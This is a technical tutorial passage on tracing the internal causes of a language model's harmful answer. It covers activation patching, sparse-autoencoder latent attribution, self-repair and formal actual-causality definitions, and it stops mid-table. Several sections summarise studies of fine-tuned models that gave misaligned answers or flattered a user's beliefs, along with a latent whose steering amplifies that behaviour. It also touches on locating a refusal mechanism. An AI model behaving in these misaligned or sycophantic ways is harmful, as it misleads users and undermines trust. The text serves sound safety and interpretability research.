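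The evidence supports much less than that, mainly because most of the published pairs differ in topic as well as harmfulness. The harmless requests keep the syntax of the harmful ones, but "bomb" becomes "cake" or "book", and "firearms" becomes "computers". A late MLP that only carries the word "book" would bring the next token closer to the harmless run and get a positive score. A few pairs avoid this problem, such as one that replaces "exploit" with "identify" in a request about software vulnerabilities.

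The study also classifies runs by the prompt rather than the model's output. If a model refuses to explain bomb-making, making its run more like the harmless one means making it refuse less, so a high score may identify part of the refusal mechanism. In the researchers' case study of "bomb" and "book", patching layer 22 had the largest effect, 0.26, and changed the most likely next token from "calor" to "shelter". They interpret this as bypassing the safeguards, but neither word looks like the start of a refusal or a tutorial.

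The layer results also have a problem. Ganguli and Moraffah write that they replaced all the hidden states at a layer with those from the harmless run. If these hidden states were the residual stream at every position, all later layers would compute the same thing as for the harmless prompt, and every layer would get the highest possible score. The scores near or below zero suggest that they replaced something narrower. The neuron results don't establish sparsity either. Patching small blocks of neurons had effects of around one ten-thousandth, with no significant peak, which fits a function spread over many neurons at least as well as a sparse one.

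*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* describes a different intervention, removing chosen weights from the network. Harmful generation depended on a compact set of weights that was shared across types of harm and distinct from the weights behind benign abilities. Testing several types of harm together with harmless abilities is a better safeguard against confusing a topic with harmfulness, but a reviewer of one incident can get similar protection with less work by keeping the topic fixed. In the medicines case, both prompts would name the same two drugs and mention a doctor, and only the doctor's verdict would change.

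### Estimating many ablations at once

Exact patching requires running the network once per component for every prompt. That is feasible for a few hundred heads but not for millions of candidate components. Even at ten runs a second, testing two million components on a single prompt would take more than two days.

Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with an estimate. The gradient of the harm margin gives the rate at which the margin changes with each number in an activation. A single backward pass, the procedure also used in training, computes this gradient for all components. If an ablation would change an activation by δ, the estimated change in the margin is the gradient multiplied by δ. This first-order approximation assumes that the margin changes linearly with the activation.

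Researchers at OpenAI used this method to search for the causes of bad answers among the latents of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection. Each direction is called a latent, and OpenAI describes latents as often interpretable by humans. Latents can be more useful to search than heads or neurons, which may each take part in many unrelated computations. OpenAI's autoencoder has 2 million latents and reads activations from a middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, according to *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*.

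Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, start from mean ablation. Let L be the loss of the harmful answer, which is minus its log-probability. Let a be the activation vector at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, and d the latent's direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product a·d measures how far the activation points along d. Mean ablation replaces a·d with ā·d, which changes the activation vector by

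δ = −((a − ā)·d) d

If g is the gradient of L with respect to a, the first-order estimate of the change in loss is

g·δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

The right-hand side is the latent's attribution. It is positive if removing the latent would raise the loss, making the harmful answer less likely. Once a backward pass has produced g, scoring each latent takes only two dot products, so scoring all 2 million takes little compute. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the attribution over the tokens of the prompt.

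Some latents make almost any answer to a prompt more likely, such as those that respond to the prompt's language. To cancel out this effect, the researchers compute the attribution for a safe answer to the same prompt and subtract it. The result estimates how far mean ablation would lower the harm margin between the two answers. Suppose a latent's projection a·d is 3 and its average is 1. If g·d is −0.5 for the harmful answer and +0.2 for the safe one, the attributions are 0.5 × 2 = 1 and −0.2 × 2 = −0.4, so ablating the latent should lower the margin by about 1 − (−0.4) = 1.4. The two calculations differ only in the gradient, because the activations come from the prompt and the answer that follows cannot affect them.

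### Two case studies and a shared latent

In the first case study, OpenAI had trained a model to give inaccurate health information, and the model then behaved badly on other subjects too, a pattern known as emergent misalignment. Dupre la Tour and Mossing sampled 35 pairs of answers, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer to the same prompt, and selected the 100 latents with the largest average difference in attribution. Many of the top latents had directions close to words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral".

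The second model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. The researchers sampled 148 pairs of undesirable and appropriate answers and again kept the top 100 latents.

They then tested each latent by steering, which pushes the activations along a chosen direction while the model writes new text. They steered the misaligned model away from each latent and a well-behaved model towards it, and had GPT-5 grade the misalignment experiment. In both studies, many of the latents changed the behaviour. They also tested the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the misaligned and well-behaved models. Fewer of these could change the behaviour, and their average effect was smaller. This is fairly strong evidence that attribution is better than comparing activity at finding latents with causal influence. Attribution also requires only one model.

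The same latent had the highest attribution in both case studies. Steering with it also increased each kind of bad behaviour the most, misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The researchers call it the "provocative" feature because steering with it tends to produce aggressive and extreme text, and the passages that activate it most are long political arguments.

### When the estimate fails

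The straight-line assumption fails if the gradient changes much between the original activation and its replacement. Dupre la Tour and Mossing give the example of a sigmoid, a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. Suppose a component has activation a = 6, its effect on the output is 1/(1 + e^(−a)), and the reviewer wants to replace the activation with 0.

| Method | Fall in the output |
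|---|---|
| Slope at 6 | 0.015 |
| Slope and curvature at 6 | 0.059 |
| Slope and curvature, in five steps from 6 to 0 | 0.488 |
| Exact ablation | 0.498 |

The slope at 6 is tiny because the curve has levelled off, so the first-order estimate is more than 30 times too small. A component that pushed the harmful answer far past the point of certainty could therefore look unimportant.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured such errors on 14 model-task combinations, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five most important components, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in true effects. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, one head that responds to repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching but only 27th by the estimate. A reviewer who ran exact tests only on the 20 highest estimates would have missed this head.

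Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how later parts of the network respond to the change, which can't be predicted from the component alone. They propose a warning score, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. In the sigmoid example, it is about 3. On the model Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but nearly two thirds of its warnings were false alarms. Adding the curvature term usually reduced the error. On one task, however, a single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five smaller steps brought it down to 18%.

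Another approach is to measure a few components exactly and use the errors in their attribution estimates to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that this reduced errors in average effects over many prompts by 75% to 79% on a factual task. On a single prompt, which is the usual situation in a review, it was at most 26% better than spending the same computing time on exact tests of the components with the largest estimates. For one incident, it seems best to use attribution to make a generous shortlist and to base the finding on exact ablations.

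### What a latent can do and what it did

Steering shows that a latent can produce a behaviour. To show that it did so in a particular incident, the reviewer also needs to know how active it was at the time. Suppose the "provocative" latent was at its average level throughout the medicines conversation. Then (a − ā)·d is zero, mean ablation changes nothing, and the latent contributed no more to the "Yes" than it does to an average conversation. Steering a model towards it might still produce dangerous medical advice, because steering raises the latent above its level in the incident.

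Dupre la Tour and Mossing similarly distinguish gradients from attribution. A latent with a large gradient could make an answer more likely, but its attribution is large only if it is also active on the prompt. They recommend calculating attribution on answers that the model wrote, and the harmful answer in an incident log meets this condition.

Steering the misaligned model away from a latent is closer to ablation, but it also produces new text, so it is more useful for choosing a remedy than for explaining one recorded answer. The rankings also use averages over 35 or 148 pairs, so the top latent overall may not have mattered most in any single pair. To reach a finding about the incident, the reviewer can mean-ablate each of the 100 shortlisted latents on the original prompt and recalculate the harm margin between the recorded answer and a safe one, which takes about 100 runs of the network.

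## Decide which components count as causes when several could produce the harm

In the two-head example, ablating head A has a total effect of zero because its backup, head B, makes up for the loss. A's direct effect, with B held at its original value, is 3. This kind of self-repair is common in language models, so a total effect near zero is not good evidence that a component had no part in the harm.

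### Self-repair

Researchers first reported this compensation in GPT-2 small, on the indirect-object task. When they ablated the heads that copy the correct name to the output, other heads partly replaced them. The researchers suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so favours redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only explanation.

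They ablated each layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts and compared its total and direct effects on the logit of the most likely next token. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since losing a layer should also disrupt the later ones. When an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer raised the token's logit more than before, and late MLP layers, which often lower the top token's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

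Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. For head A, the harm margin changes by 0 and the direct effect by −3, so self-repair is 0 − (−3) = 3, a complete repair. In real models the repair was usually partial, and it varied greatly between tokens even for the same head. Sometimes it overshot, and the model predicted the token better without the head. Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation", but they identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

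One source of self-repair is rescaling: before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the stream, so the remaining components have more effect on the logits. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this accounts for 30% of self-repair. Rescaling should matter less to a reviewer who uses the harm margin, because it multiplies both logits by the same factor. This changes the size of the margin but, apart from small constant terms, not its sign.

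In the other mechanism, neurons partly cancel a head's output. Suppose a head adds 3 to the margin and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 2.1. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the margin falls by only 0.9. A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair, but they differed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

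### Opposition that exists before the ablation

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation after all. In their account, later components already respond to a component's signal in the unaltered network, many of them by opposing it. Ablation removes the signal they were opposing, so nothing has to switch on when the component fails.

In each of their four models, they started from the one or two neurons that mattered most to the true-or-false verdict, which they call the core. They then varied the dose on the core from +1 (its original activation) to −1 (a full swap) and measured how much each later direction supported the verdict. Within that range the support E followed a straight line:

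E = own + γλ

Here λ is the dose, "own" is the support that doesn't depend on the core's signal, and γ is how strongly a direction responds to that signal. A direction with a negative γ is a counterweight, which supports the verdict more as the core's signal weakens. One with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

Head B fits this law if the two heads can take values between on and off. A dose of λ sets A to (1 + λ)/2, which makes B (1 − λ)/2. B then adds 3B = 1.5 − 1.5λ to the margin, so "own" is 1.5 and γ is −1.5.

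| Dose on head A | Value of A | Points from A | Points from B | Harm margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

B adds nothing in the actual run because its own support and its opposition to A happen to cancel. A true backup would stay at zero until A fell below some threshold and then switch on, which a straight line can't describe.

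Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions, and 68 responded reliably to the core, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. They fitted the lines at three doses and checked them at two doses in between, with a median error of 9% of a direction's range. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the verdict's margin by 2.1 in the unaltered model but raised it by 3.9 after the researchers pushed the core far enough. On GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all as counterweights. So at least some of what researchers had called backup was a response already active before the ablation.

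This is good evidence about these directions, but the claim is broader than the evidence. The researchers tested only directions whose output favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity, and a gentle curve might have fitted as well as the line. Thirteen directions and three heads did not pass the test. The strength of a response correlated with how closely the core's output weights matched the later direction's input weights (0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model). This may be the most useful result for a reviewer, who could use it to list likely counterweights before running any ablations.

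### Missed causes and broken chains

Mueller connects self-repair to two older problems in the philosophy of causation, preemption and overdetermination. Backup heads are a case of preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome and a backup would have produced it if the first had not. In overdetermination, two or more causes are present and each is enough to produce the outcome. Mueller expects a simple ablation to reveal the active component in preemption and miss only the backup. That is right if the backup compensates only partly for the active component. If it compensates fully, as head B does, ablating either head alone doesn't change the outcome, and the reviewer misses both.

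In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of full overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components usually add up, so removing one lowers the margin even if the answer stays the same. But he thinks ablation studies probably miss many causes, because engineers can often remove large parts of a trained network without much loss of performance.

The other problem is that an outcome may not depend on an earlier event, even when each step between them depends on the one before. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but survival did not depend on the boulder, since without it there would have been no danger. Mueller expects this to be normal in neural networks, where thousands of routes connect one layer to another and a component's influence on the next step may cancel out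 before the output.

Mueller found causes that an earlier analysis of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, had missed. That analysis mapped the features that help the model continue a numbered list with "4" after "1, 2, 3". It kept only features that changed the final prediction, so its map included a layer 3 feature for the next item in a series but no arrows leading into it. Mueller reran the analysis with that feature's activation as the outcome and found features for particular numbers in the earliest layer, features for sequences of numbers in the next, and then features for increasing sequences, which fed the one in layer 3.

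In the medicines case, a reviewer who kept only components with a large effect on the harm margin might find the head that raises it but miss the components that pass that head information about the doctor's approval. But keeping every local influence soon makes the graph too large to understand. Mueller's map included features for citation marks, which probably reflected the sample texts more than the way the model counts. He recommends using more varied prompts to filter out such features, and reading each arrow as a claim only about the two nodes it connects.

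### A definition of actual cause

An actual cause is an event that caused a particular outcome in a particular case. McGrath and colleagues suggested that work on actual causes might help to decide whether responsibility lies with the component that was active or with those that compensate for its loss. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, describe the definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl as perhaps the most prominent. The two published it in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. In a causal model without cycles, with the exogenous variables at their actual values, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

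1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set W of other endogenous variables, which may be empty, and a different value x′, such that the outcome would not have happened if X had been x′ and every variable in W had kept its actual value.
3. X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

X may be one variable or several. If there are several, each is part of a cause.

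In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw still counts as a cause, because if we keep fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and remove her throw, the bottle survives. Billy's throw does not count, because if we remove it, the bottle still shatters no matter which other facts we keep fixed.

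In the two-head example, the outcome is a positive harm margin, and the actual run had A = 1 and B = 0. A supplied all the points that made the margin positive, and setting it to 0 while holding B at 0 gives m = 0 + 0 − 2 = −2, so A is an actual cause of the harmful answer. Changing B from 0 to 1 would only raise the margin to 4, so B is not an actual cause.

When W is empty, the second condition is the "but for" test, which uses the total effect. When W contains every other component, the condition uses the direct effect. A component qualifies if any choice of W, including those in between, makes the harm disappear. The choices in between matter. Suppose an early component C detects the approval and A copies it:

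C = x

A = C

B = x(1 − A)

m = 3A + 3B − 2

Ablating C turns A off and B on, so the margin stays at 1 and C's total effect is zero. Its direct effect is also zero, because C reaches the margin only through A. But if the reviewer holds B at 0 and lets A respond, ablating C lowers the margin to −2, so C is an actual cause. This pattern is probably common in transformers. As McGrath and colleagues note, a component can affect the logits directly only if it is at the same position in the text, so components at earlier positions have a direct effect of zero. To decide which components to hold fixed, a reviewer can ablate the component once, see which later components then contribute more to the harmful answer, and rerun the ablation with those held at their original values.

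The 2001 and 2005 versions also allowed W to take values it did not actually have, so some strange things counted as causes. In one of Halpern's examples, a man loads a second man's gun, the second man doesn't fire, and a third man shoots the prisoner. Under the 2001 version, loading the unfired gun was a cause of the death. In another example, a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. If the ballot also listed a third candidate, who got no votes, both older versions made the two losing votes causes of the victory. By the same reasoning, a component that pushed towards "No" could count as a cause of "Yes" just because the vocabulary also contains "Maybe". The 2015 version excludes loading the gun and the losing votes as causes. It also gives the natural answer for the hiker, that ducking was a cause of survival and the boulder was not.

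### When both heads are active

Now suppose B responds to the approval in the same way as A, instead of acting as a backup, so B = x. Both heads are active in the incident, and the margin is 3 + 3 − 2 = 4. The table compares the harm margins in the two versions.

| | B is a backup: B = x(1 − A) | B is always active: B = x |
|---|---|---|
| Actual run | 1 | 4 |
| A off, B free to respond | 1 | 1 |
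| A off, B held at its actual value | −2 | 1 |
| B off | 1 | 1 |
| Both off | −2 | −2 |
| Actual cause of the harm | A | A and B together |

When both heads are active, neither is an actual cause alone, because changing one while holding the other at its actual value leaves the answer harmful. The pair is a cause, and each head is part of it. Halpern gets the same result for a forest fire when lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to start it. He acknowledges that people would naturally call each of them a cause, as the older versions of the definition did. The advantage of the 2015 version is that it distinguishes this fire from one that needed both the lightning and the match, where each is a cause on its own.

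Ablating either head alone leaves the answer at "Yes" but lowers the harm margin from 4 to 1. In the backup version, the margin doesn't change. A reviewer who uses only single ablations and records only whether the model still gives the harmful answer can't tell the two versions apart.

### Degrees of responsibility

In *Responsibility and blame*, Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed grading causes by degree of responsibility, which is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause. In an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) explains that Halpern later adapted the idea to the other versions of the definition, in which the degree depends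 on the size of the cause and the number of variables held fixed. A single component's degree is 1 divided by the smallest sum of these two numbers that works.

| Model | Degree for A | Degree for the other head |
|---|---|---|
| B is a backup | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 | 0 |
| A and B are both active, and either is enough | 1/(2 + 0) = 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A and another head E are both needed | 1/(1 + 0) = 1 | 1 |

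A component's degree measures how close the outcome came to depending on that component alone, not the component's share of the harm. Head A gets 1/2 in the first row, where it supplied all of the points, and again in the second, where it supplied half. In the third row the degrees add up to 2. The degree is helpful for deciding what to examine next but is a poor guide to how much each component contributed.

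### Doubtful results

The definition can give a different answer when the reviewer chooses different variables. Suppose a reviewer leaves head B out of the graph and substitutes its equation into the margin:

m = 3A + 3x(1 − A) − 2

With x = 1, this equals 1 whether A is on or off, and the model no longer has a B to hold at zero, so head A is not a cause in this model. The network has not changed, and the shorter model correctly predicts the result of every ablation of A.

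Halpern considers this dependence a strength. In the forest fire example, if one adds variables that record whether the fire came from the lightning alone, the match alone or both, the lightning and the match become separate causes instead of parts of one. On his view, adding those variables shows that one cares how the fire started. That is reasonable for fires, but heads, neurons and latents are all ways to describe the same computation. Two competent reviewers could therefore choose different variables and disagree about whether the same head was a cause, without either making a mistake. A finding that a component was an actual cause needs to list the components that the reviewer treated as variables.

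Cancellation is a more serious difficulty. Suppose that head A adds 3 points, that a later neuron N responds to A by subtracting 3, and that a separate component D adds 3:

N = A

m = 3A − 3N + 3D − 2

With A and D on, the margin is 3 − 3 + 3 − 2 = 1. Ablating A also turns N off and leaves the margin at 1. But if the reviewer holds N at 1, ablating A lowers the margin to −2, so A counts as an actual cause. Its total effect is 0 and its direct effect is 3, as in the backup example. Unlike in that example, N cancelled A's contribution in the actual run, and the points that made the answer harmful came from D.

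Halpern discusses a case with the same structure. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee, and an assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there. All three versions of the definition count the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, which seems wrong. Halpern responds by considering how normal the imagined situation is. This may not help with a network. N would never be on with A off, so one could dismiss a test that combines the two as abnormal. But with A off and the approval in the prompt, a backup would never be off either, and dismissing a test that turns both off would mean not counting the head that produced the answer as a cause. It seems better to report what each component added in the actual run, which was −3 for N and 0 for the backup. Partial cancellation may be common, given how many counterweights Ahmad and colleagues found.

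The definition can also return far too many causes. Suppose 50 components each add 0.1 to the margin and the rest of the network contributes −2.05, which gives a margin of 2.95. Switching off 29 of the 50 lowers the margin to 0.05, and switching off 30 lowers it to −0.05. Each of the roughly 47 trillion possible groups of 30 is then an actual cause, and each component has a degree of responsibility of 1/30. This is correct, but it would be more useful to tell an engineer that the harm came from many small contributions and that removing any 30 of these components would have prevented it.

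### Computing actual causes

In an exact search, each component can be part of the proposed cause, held at its actual value, or free to respond. Ten components have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, which a reviewer could run in under two hours at ten runs a second. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 5 × 10⁶⁸. Halpern proves that his 2015 version of the definition is easier to compute than the older ones, but it is still hard in the worst case. Computing degrees of responsibility is also hard. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) gives an algorithm for the 2005 version that halves the range of possible degrees at each step. It needs few steps, but each requires solving a problem that theorists believe is harder than any in the class NP.

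*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) presents a method that avoids checking the combinations one by one. It covers yes-or-no features of a network's input, such as whether a loan applicant has high expenses, and uses a causal model of how the features affect each other. To test a proposed cause, the method leaves the roles of the other features open and computes limits on the network's output. If the outcome would persist everywhere within those limits, the method discards all the combinations at once. If the outcome would disappear everywhere within them, the method has found a cause. Otherwise, it fixes the role of one more feature and repeats the calculation for each half of the combinations.

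In one example, a network rates an applicant as high risk. High expenses are a cause on their own. Negative cash flow is also a cause, but only if one holds fixed the applicant's lack of unsecured exposure, which would otherwise change with the cash flow.

The method finished every test with up to 28 features within three minutes, even though 28 features allow 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations of roles. With 20 features it took a median of 5.8 seconds, compared with 92 seconds for trying every combination. At 30 features a third of the runs timed out. Of the 115 completed runs, 69% had more than one minimal cause and 18% had none, so a review that stops at the first cause it finds will often be incomplete. Network size had little effect on running time, but the largest network had only 8,160 hidden units. Strobel and colleagues tested only input features as causes, not heads or neurons. A shortlist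 of 28 heads would have as many combinations, but the limits would probably be much looser for a large transformer.

Other researchers have applied actual causality to machines that act over time. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) studies 32 crashes of a simulated car driven by a neural network. For each crash, the researchers looked for the smallest set of obstacles that would reproduce it with all the others removed. They considered only obstacles that the car had observed, and they required the car to hit the same obstacle as in the original crash, because removing one obstacle can cause a different crash. A reviewer of a chatbot needs a similar rule, because after an ablation the answer may still be harmful but for a different reason, such as a dangerous dose instead of a wrong "Yes".

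With 15 obstacles, trying every set of observed obstacles took a median of 1,152 simulations. A faster method first removed obstacles at random to estimate each one's degree of responsibility, added them back in that order until the crash recurred, and then trimmed the set. With 200 random trials, it needed 399 simulations in total. Both methods found sets with a median size of three obstacles. With six obstacles, the full search needed only 64 simulations, while the other method needed 237. Both methods find sets of obstacles that are sufficient for a crash. Elimelech and colleagues think that sets whose removal would prevent the crash may explain failures better, but leave them to future work.

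When there are too many variables for an exact search, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) propose sampling in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*. Halpern's second condition is met if some set W makes the outcome depend on X. Their method draws many candidate sets at random and averages the results, which gives a score instead of a yes or no. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is above zero exactly when X is an actual cause. The method needs a causal model that can be run under interventions, and a neural network already is one. The method's main weakness is that it can miss rare combinations. If head A's role is visible only when ten backups all stay off, and the sampler holds each one off with a probability of one half, only about one sample in a thousand will show it.

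### Ablating several components together

Joint ablation is simpler than any of these methods. At ten runs a second, testing all 10,296 pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small takes about 17 minutes, and testing all 487,344 groups of three takes about 14 hours. Larger groups or models need a search that skips most of the combinations.

In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) show that the effects of individual components do not reliably predict their joint effect. They patched pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small and measured the change in gender bias. The joint change was larger than the sum of the two separate changes for some pairs and smaller for others. Choosing the components with the largest individual effects can therefore miss the most important group.

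The search gives each component a weight μ between 0 and 1. At 0 the component keeps its normal value, at 1 it takes its value from a different prompt, and in between it takes a weighted average of the two. Because the weights are continuous, the search can adjust them all at once using gradients. A penalty pushes each weight towards 0 or 1 and limits how many end up at 1. On one gender-bias task in GPT-2 medium, the search was 229 times faster than a greedy method, which adds the best component one at a time, and performed nearly as well. It performed better than picking the components with the largest individual effects, and was 1.76 times faster.

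The two-head example with the backup is a hard case for all three methods. Let α and β be the dials for A and B, with the replacement values coming from a prompt that doesn't mention a doctor. Then A = 1 − α and B = α(1 − β), and the margin is

m = 3(1 − α) + 3α(1 − β) − 2 = 1 − 3αβ

When both dials are at 0, moving either one alone has no effect, so a greedy method has no basis for choosing between the heads. The gradient is also zero. If a gradient search starts with both dials at one half, the margin is 0.25 and turning up either dial lowers it at a rate of 1.5, so the search moves towards ablating both heads. A reviewer who gets no result from one starting point should therefore try another.

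Yan and colleagues choose a group for its average effect over a set of prompts, so the reviewer still has to test the group on the prompt from the incident. Even if ablating the whole group prevents the harm, some of its members may not have been causes. In this example, the search returns A and B, and ablating both prevents the harmful answer. But B was off throughout the incident, and ablating A while holding B at zero shows that A alone was the actual cause.

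## Check whether the intervention and the explanation can be trusted

The test that singled out head A kept head B at zero while A was off and the prompt still mentioned the doctor. The network never enters that state by itself, because B is A's backup. Many ablations have this problem to some degree. Training shaped the later layers to handle activations that occur in practice, so they may respond arbitrarily to other combinations. If the harmful answer disappears after an ablation, the reviewer may have removed its cause or pushed the network into a state where it behaves differently for unrelated reasons.

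### Activations the network never produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call an activation divergent if it lies outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. They prove that patching individual neurons will eventually create such activations. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose natural values fill a disc of radius 1. One prompt gives the values (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Patching the first neuron's value from the first prompt into the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Patching avoids this for all pairs of prompts only if every combination of the neurons' individual values can occur naturally.

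Grant and colleagues also measured divergence for three common techniques in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first adds the average difference between two groups of prompts to an activation. The second replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which directions in activation space carry one variable of a proposed explanation and patches only those. With all three, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the conclusions of such studies wrong.

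Whether divergence matters depends on the claim being made. If the next layer uses only the sum of two neurons, changing their values from (2, 3) to (0, 5) changes nothing downstream, even if (0, 5) never occurs naturally. The divergence is therefore harmless to a claim about what the next layer computes, but not to a claim about how much the first neuron contributed, since its contribution has gone from 2 to 0.

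Divergence does damage when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that was idle in the real case. In a worked example by Grant and colleagues, an activation consists of four numbers (a, b, c, d) and feeds three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, b − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network chooses class A if the sum of the three is positive. Each class has two natural activations. The experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B activation to turn it into class A.

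| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, first: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

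Both patches produce the answer the experimenter hoped for, but the first works only through u₃. Because u₃ is zero on every natural input, that patch gives no evidence about how the network normally recognises class A.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations and checking whether the effect survives. Here it doesn't, which they take as proof that divergence caused it. But the nearest mixture can also be an activation the network never produces. Here it is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two class A activations, and the sum for it is 0 even though both activations in the average belong to class A. Mean ablation carries the same risk, because an average of natural activations can be a state that never occurs.

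A patch can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Suppose the example has a further signal from the context that can push the network towards a third class, C. After the first patch, the network still chooses A when this signal is below 0.75, but chooses C when it is above 0.75. Without the patch, the network chooses C only when the signal exceeds 1.25. An ablation that appears to cause no problems on the incident's prompt may therefore cause a new fault on another, and nobody can test every context. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention diverges and trying it in several contexts.

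### Reducing and measuring divergence

DAS normally learns its directions by rewarding patches that produce the answer the proposed explanation predicts, whichever pathway the network uses to get there. Grant and colleagues add a second term to this training. For each patched activation h, they take the natural activations that have the properties the patch was meant to create, and call their average h*. The added loss is

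½|h − h*|² − ½cos(h, h*)

where cos is 1 if the two vectors point the same way. The term therefore penalises patched activations that lie far from natural ones.

In a 7-billion-parameter model, giving this loss term a small weight reduced divergence without making the patches less accurate. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of the term alone lowered divergence from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was above 99% either way, and the learned directions worked better on classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues say that lower divergence reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it, and that they have no general method for recognising harmful divergence. The loss term can't help with an ordinary ablation of a head, because there are no directions to learn.

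A reviewer can still measure how far the altered activations diverge from natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this for Gemma 3 using natural activations from 3,000 trials, and finds that the changes in direction and length are about as large as those that occur naturally. Its more convincing result is that patching one position in the text restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching the next position restored none, although the activations at both were equally close to the originals. A general disturbance of the network would probably have affected both.

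The *reward-lens* library automatically warns about unusual activations. It measures how many standard deviations an activation lies from the average, taking all its dimensions together, and by default flags anything above 2. A natural activation with 64 dimensions lies about 8 standard deviations from the average by this measure, so the default would flag almost everything. It would be better to set the threshold using natural activations that were not used to estimate the average. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) offers a way to test such detectors. It gives real models extra pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts, so the researchers know which interventions succeed for the wrong reason.

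### Patching and ablation measure different quantities

Two methods can disagree about a component even when the activations look normal and no other component compensates. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, considers components that each add a separate amount to a score such as the harm margin. If a component adds q(x) on the harmful prompt x and q(x′) on the safe prompt x′, then

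- patching in the safe value changes the margin by q(x′) − q(x);
- ablating the component changes the margin by −q(x).

The effect of patching a component depends on how its activation differs between the two prompts, while the effect of ablating it depends on its activation on the harmful prompt. The size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other.

This example reverses the signs in Khemais's example to fit a harmful answer. Two components each add 0.5 to the margin on the harmful prompt and subtract 1 from it on the safe one. The rest of the network adds nothing.

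| Intervention on the harmful run | Harm margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
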